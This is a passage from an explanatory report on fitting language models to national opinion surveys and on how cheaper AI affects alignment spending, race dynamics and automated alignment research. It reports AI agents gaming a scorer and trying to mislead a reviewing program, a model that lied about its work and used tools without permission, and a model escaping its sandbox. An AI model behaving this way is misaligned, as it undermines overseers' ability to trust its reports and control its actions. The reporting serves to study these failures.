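However, the five adapted models were far more alike than the five countries. The average distance between two countries' profiles was 0.494, but between two adapted models it was 0.089, so training kept just 18% of the variation.

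Most of India's improvement probably came from a shift that all five adapters shared, such as a move away from the original model's unusually Western answers. If another country's adapter is 0.089 away from the Indian one, its error against India's profile can be at most 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032, which is still 21% below the original model's. Even after training, the Indian model was almost twice as far from India's profile as two typical countries are from each other. Scoring each adapter against every country's profile would show how much it had learned about its own country.

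When people in India, Brazil and Japan compared replies from the adapted and original models, they chose the adapted model's as more typical of their country 66% of the time. A shared shift could also explain some of that preference.

Training method accounts for part of the lost variation. When Agarwal and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate the preferred replies, it kept 23% of the variation after one pass and 30% after two. One pass of imitation takes less computation than one pass of preference training, because the model learns from one reply instead of comparing two. The formula for β also predicts this improvement. With β = 0.1, the setting used here, preference training produces models that almost always give A, whether 60% or 70% of a country's people prefer it. But the measure counts any difference between the adapted models, including differences in the wrong direction,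 so a higher percentage doesn't prove that each model fits its country better.

### Matching the distribution directly

Jo's experiment avoids this problem by training the model on the share of people who gave each answer. If 54% of people call education spending a top priority and 34% call it important but not a top priority, the training penalty is lowest when the model gives those answers with the same probabilities. Jo used Llama-3.2-1B, which is small enough to run on a phone, and about 1,050 questions from American opinion surveys.

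On questions the model had not seen, its average distance from people's answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13. At 100 tokens per question, even 50 passes over the questions, the maximum Jo allowed, would take only about 3 × 10^16 operations, or half a minute on the chip in the earlier example.

A simpler fix got more than halfway there. Jo reduced the distance to 0.17 by adjusting only the model's sampling temperature, not its weights. Temperature can't change which answer has the highest probability, so it helps with overconfidence but can't correct a model whose top answer differs from the majority view.

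Fine-tuning had side effects that the temperature change would avoid. The model trained on opinion surveys scored lower on most subjects in a general-knowledge exam. Another copy, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, improved on that exam but often stopped its jokes before the punchline and cut off about a third of its stories. A model with only 1 billion weights may be especially prone to such losses.

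### Separate models, prompts and adapters

Another approach, Modular Pluralism, trains a separate model for each community and combines their answers. Jo objects that it works only if each model represents its community well, which is hard to check. The approach also takes more computation at inference. With six community models as large as the main one, each answer takes about seven times the computation of the main model alone. If each community model is a tenth of that size, an answer takes 1.6 times as much.

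In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to do the same job with prompts alone. For each survey question and country, their system picks relevant traits such as age and religion, uses public statistics to list groups with those traits, and writes several perspectives for each group. A model then predicts how someone with each perspective would answer, and the system averages the predictions. The table shows the distance from people's real answers on questions set aside for testing, so lower is better.

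| Method | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the country in the prompt | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Separate community models | 0.305 | 0.316 | 0.308 | 0.315 |
| LoRA adapter trained on survey answers | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |
| Demographic Pluralism | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |

The prompting method beat the community models by 4 to 14% here and by 13 to 25% on the full set of questions. The smaller lead is the safer estimate, because the larger one came mainly from the community models scoring worse on the full set, while the prompting methods' scores hardly changed.

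The adapter gave both the best and the worst results in the table. Training on real survey answers left Qwen2.5 further from those answers than before, which should not happen, so that run probably went wrong. A developer with good survey data and time to tune the training might well do better with an adapter than with prompts.

Prompting also takes substantial computation. The full run took about 17 hours, nearly the same as the community models (presumably not counting the time to train them). On a smaller set of health questions, prompting took three times as long as the community models. The extra perspectives seem worth the added computation. In a test with Qwen2.5, using several perspectives per group instead of one cut the distance by a third for countries and by 30% for groups within them. But the benefit levelled off at 20 to 30 perspectives in total, and five already gave good results.

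Using a larger model to write the perspectives didn't help. When Wu and colleagues switched from a model with 7 billion weights to one with 32 billion, the distance rose slightly on the full set and by about a fifth on the health questions.

For a chatbot in constant use, adapters probably take the least computation of these options, because the developer trains them once and each answer then takes almost the same computation as before. A rank-16 adapter covering all the main weight matrices in Llama-3.1-8B has about 42 million parameters, or half a percent of the model's total. Adapters for all 92 countries in the values survey would take up less than 8 gigabytes, compared with almost 1,500 for 92 full copies of the model. The developer would still have to decide when to use them, since someone in Japan who asks for career advice may not want the average Japanese answer.

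## Do cheaper AI systems lead developers to spend more or less on alignment?

Developers can put what they save on running a model into safety checks, lower prices or a larger model. Competition favours alignment work that customers notice, so cheaper AI by itself probably does little for other alignment work. In 2026 OpenAI accepted a large computing overhead and gave up a model it was about to release, both for safety, but only after its own models had misbehaved.

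### What customers will pay for

Leike argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that, among companies with equally capable pretrained models, one that loses some performance by aligning its model more carefully will tend to lose the customers who care about that performance. Customers who connect their own software to a model can switch easily. He thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive, because a company that charges 10% more than its competitors could lose many customers in the long run. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with safety measures that interfered with some legitimate uses. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer such measures and became more widely used, though Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways.

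By the same argument, a company needs no outside pressure to pay for alignment that improves its product. Leike thought most of OpenAI's customers would have preferred InstructGPT to a pretrained model of similar size, even if OpenAI had spent much more inference compute on the pretrained model.

A general fall in the price of computation does little to reduce the safer model's cost disadvantage, because that model still costs 10% more than its rivals. The gap shrinks only when the safeguards become cheaper relative to the model, as Anthropic's filters did.

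### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a harsher competition, in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

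A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The enmity, e, is 0 if teams don't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e / µ. It also adds ε to the chance of a disaster if it wins, which happens one time in n, so the cost is ε / n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost, at

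s = µ / (e × n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The table works through one case and some changes to it.

| Case | Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Safety chosen (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Twice as many teams | 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Twice the enmity | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Twice the range of capability | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0% |

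Cheaper computation could make this race more dangerous in two ways. More teams could afford to enter, which would raise n. If weaker teams also caught up with stronger ones, differences in capability would shrink, lowering µ, and cutting corners on safety would more often decide who wins.

Making safety more efficient has the opposite effect. The model assumes that each unit of safety requires giving up one unit of capability. If it requires giving up k units instead, the same reasoning gives s = µ / (k × e × n), so halving k from 1 to 0.5 in the starting case raises safety from 0.5 to 1. This gives developers a good reason to make safeguards more efficient first.

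The percentages mean little for companies that share the chatbot market, because the model assumes one team wins everything. It also assumes safety never helps a team win, which rules out cases like InstructGPT. But it shows why a company might cut safety even though every company would prefer that none did.

### When safer technology invites more risk

The teams in that model have to race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models competitors who can choose to wait, and finds that making a technology safer can then raise the total risk.

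Making a powerful AI system safer can increase the risk that developers take. In a hypothetical example, two rivals both choose a weaker system with a 5% risk of disaster over a powerful one with a 20% risk. Researchers then cut the powerful system's risk to 12%. If that persuades the rivals to use it, the risk they take rises from 5% to 12%. The research would have had to bring the powerful system's risk below 5% to leave everyone better off.

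In the full model, two states gain technical knowledge over time. At each step they can wait, use the most powerful version they know how to build, or use a weaker version that they understand better. When losing the race is 30% as bad for a state as a disaster (e = 0.3), both states always use their most powerful version if its risk per attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the state that is behind holds back, and above 20% the leader waits too. Safety work that lowers the risk per attempt from just over 20% to just under 17% therefore makes a disaster more likely over the whole race. Below 17%, further improvements reduce the total risk because both states are already using their most powerful version.

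Stafford and colleagues were writing about military technology that becomes safer, not cheaper. Their argument applies to AI companies if a cheaper safeguard lets them make their strongest model safer for the same money. It matters only when a company is holding a model back because of its risks. Companies that already release their strongest models have no stronger ones left to release, so better safeguards should simply help. That probably describes most releases, but a cheap partial fix could lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have shelved.

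### Where the savings go

Sara Hooker, who led the pruning experiments at Google and now runs the AI company Adaption, argues that businesses waste money by using very large models for everything. Goldman (2026), in *The AI industry spent years chasing bigger models. Now it’s chasing efficiency*, quotes her estimate that "probably 90% of problems are very easy". If a business moved those requests to a model that costs a tenth as much, its bill would fall to

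0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

of what it was. Hooker's case is about cost, and the business could spend the other 81% on anything. She also wants models that keep learning after release, so that customers stop paying for the same mistakes again and again. That could save a lot of computation, but it would make safety testing more expensive. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a model that changes every week would need testing every week.

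Some of the savings will probably go into more use, which economists call a rebound effect. If the cost of an answer halves and people ask for three times as many, total spending rises by half. Spending on a filter that adds 1% to the cost of each answer also rises by half, but three times as many harmful answers slip past it unless it improves. Limited supply seems to be holding back use of the best models. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because use of its Astra model was straining its capacity. A company in that position would probably use an efficiency gain to serve more people, although one full subscription plan doesn't show how large the rebound would be.

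A developer can also spend the savings on a more capable model. Research and development compute was the largest expense at all three companies in Epoch AI's estimates. A more capable model can require more alignment work. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI gave up, was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks alone but more deceptive than the model immediately before it. Nobody can tell from a single model whether the extra capability caused the extra deception.

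Cheap models are also available to attackers. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. Price is only part of the explanation for the rise, because a downloaded model also runs without its developer's filters.

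Stafford and colleagues give another reason to worry about wider access among serious competitors. In their model, a state that is hopelessly behind gives up and takes no risks, while one that is behind but still able to win may cut corners if it badly wants to win. Cheaper technology can give a state that had given up a chance of winning, and so a reason to cut corners. But cheap models also let people with small budgets study safety, and many of the compression experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer.

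### Paying AI to do alignment research

Leike saw one use of AI for which a high alignment tax might be acceptable. An AI system that does alignment research doesn't have to win customers from a rival, so it matters less if careful supervision makes it slow and expensive. Suppose the research needed for each new model would cost 1% as much as developing the model. A tax of 1,000% adds ten times the original cost, so the research now costs

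1% × (1 + 10) = 11%

of development. The total bill rises by about 10%, which is bearable if rivals do the same. A company that pays alone is back in the market argument, though with a smaller handicap than 10%. Research and development compute made up 42% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, so a 10% rise in that item would add about 4% to its costs.

Leike warned that the calculation holds only if the tax doesn't keep growing from one generation to the next. If the next model costs 11 times as much to use as an unaligned one, on top of the first tax, the research for its successor costs 1% × 11 × 11, or 121% of the cost of development. He also considered that researchers might find a solution that works for every later model. They would pay for it only once, so a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable as long as humanity could raise the money in time.

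By August 2026 AI agents were doing some of this work cheaply. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one failure at a time to fix in a small open model. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy and obeying jailbreaks. Each agent read what the others had tried, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and got back a score. For each of three to five benchmarks, the score was

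(result after training − result before) / (perfect result − result before)

and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of these, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero. The agents couldn't use a stronger model's answers as training data. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea for each one, taking 6.4 hours on average.

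That comparison favours the agents. The people had up to eight hours to write down one idea and couldn't test or revise it, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing what to measure and agents searching for methods.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Running five agents for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips for training, while one researcher's eight-hour day cost $1,200. Even with Leike's 1,000% alignment tax, an agent would cost $44 an hour, so the developer could afford a great deal of supervision.

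The agents clearly needed some supervision. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. The count excludes any cheating the monitor missed, and the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

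In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found 2,400 training examples that brought the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little effort, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, and the released model may be much better aligned in ways the audit doesn't cover.

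### Can AI judge which research is worth doing?

All these failures had benchmarks, but developers also have to decide what to study when there is no benchmark to improve on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could make this kind of judgment by asking them to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. It used 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed strong preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Nearly all the models scored close enough to 50% that they might have been guessing.

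Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, choosing correctly in 69% of them. This implies that it chose correctly in only about 4 of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Eighteen pairs are too few to prove much, but research managers often have to choose between proposals that answer the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well each proposal answers the question it was given.

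A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that the test underestimates both people and the model, since people seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model wrote little and couldn't search the web. More effort might well raise the model's score. But tests of other kinds of research had results similar to those of *TASTE*. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports that 14 models made the right choice at about 51% of decision points in research tasks. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written research proposals with papers that people published in 2026. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected chance of success.

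Proposals that look better than they are would be a particular problem in alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. The developer would then release a dangerous model, believing it was safe. Lower costs don't help, and may make the problem worse if they let a company produce more research than anyone can check.

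Chen and colleagues also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability when failures appear only after days of work, because each experiment then takes days. Cheaper computation speeds up research on both, but capability research usually gets clearer feedback.

### What developers have paid so far

Companies rarely publish how much of their computation goes to safety. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, August 2026) reports one figure. At 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of other work, monitoring takes 20 / 120, or about 17%, of the computation wherever it applies, which may not be all of OpenAI's computation.

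The overhead is twice the tax that Leike thought might put customers off, and OpenAI accepted it although no law required it. But the circumstances were unusual. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was running it. OpenAI then paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Anthropic saw no need to pause. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI gave no date for resuming its largest reinforcement learning run.

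OpenAI accepted another delay the next month. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that the company had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

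OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up a better product for safety, though OpenAI may have sacrificed less than it seems. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before, so it had new products to sell. It had also been turning away subscribers that month for lack of capacity, and a company that can't serve all its customers loses less by delaying a new model. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced a replacement in November, roughly a month after the planned date. A smaller company with one ageing model would have found the same decision much harder. Customers would also have noticed the model's faults, and they don't want an assistant that lies about its work, so OpenAI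 had some commercial reason to cancel it too.

### Making everyone pay

Leike's market argument applies when nobody enforces a common standard. In a hypothetical example, two companies each earn $100 million. A safeguard costs $10 million, and a company that adopts it alone loses another $20 million in business to its rival. Each company that adopts it also saves itself and its rival $15 million each in expected damage from accidents and lost public trust.

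| Cost of the safeguard | Both adopt it | One adopts it alone | Its rival, without it | Neither adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 120 | 85 | 135 | 100 |
| $1 million | 129 | 112 | 117 | 100 |

In the first row, each company earns more by refusing the safeguard, whatever the other does, so without an agreement or a law both end up with $100 million instead of $120 million. In the second row, the safeguard costs a tenth as much and the loss of business falls to $2 million, so each company does better by adopting it even if its rival doesn't. Making a safeguard cheap enough can therefore remove the need for coordination, and Anthropic's filters may be cheap enough. A company still needs its rivals' cooperation for expensive steps such as postponing a model for months.

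In *Updating our preparedness framework*, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. These conditions make it harder to relax the requirements quietly, but one careless competitor could still lower the standard for others. OpenAI has since overhauled its safety controls.

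Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September 2026 that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement could be difficult. That month, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

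Competition law makes such agreements risky. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

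The experts' position seems reasonable for shared tests and warnings about dangerous behaviour, which leave each company free to compete. Guidance may not be enough for an agreement to delay model releases, because customers would have to wait for better products, and preventing such agreements between rivals is a main purpose of antitrust law. A legal requirement avoids much of this difficulty because companies can obey it without making a deal with each other. OpenAI has backed several California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. It has also promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards, with or without government support.

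Companies that coordinate have to reveal something about their progress, and Armstrong and colleagues found that information can make a race more dangerous. In the starting case above, the chance of disaster is 50% when nobody knows anyone's capability, 68% when each team knows only its own, and 61% when everyone knows everything. AI companies already know a good deal about their own models, so sharing what they know would reduce the risk in this case, though sharing can increase the risk when there is more enmity between teams.

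States face a similar problem, but they have no common government to enforce the rules. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a bargain in which the leading state shares some technical discoveries and the other state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The bargain needs no outside enforcer as long as both states gain from keeping it. When the rewards of leading are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is within certain limits, and cheaper AI could move two rivals into or out of that range.
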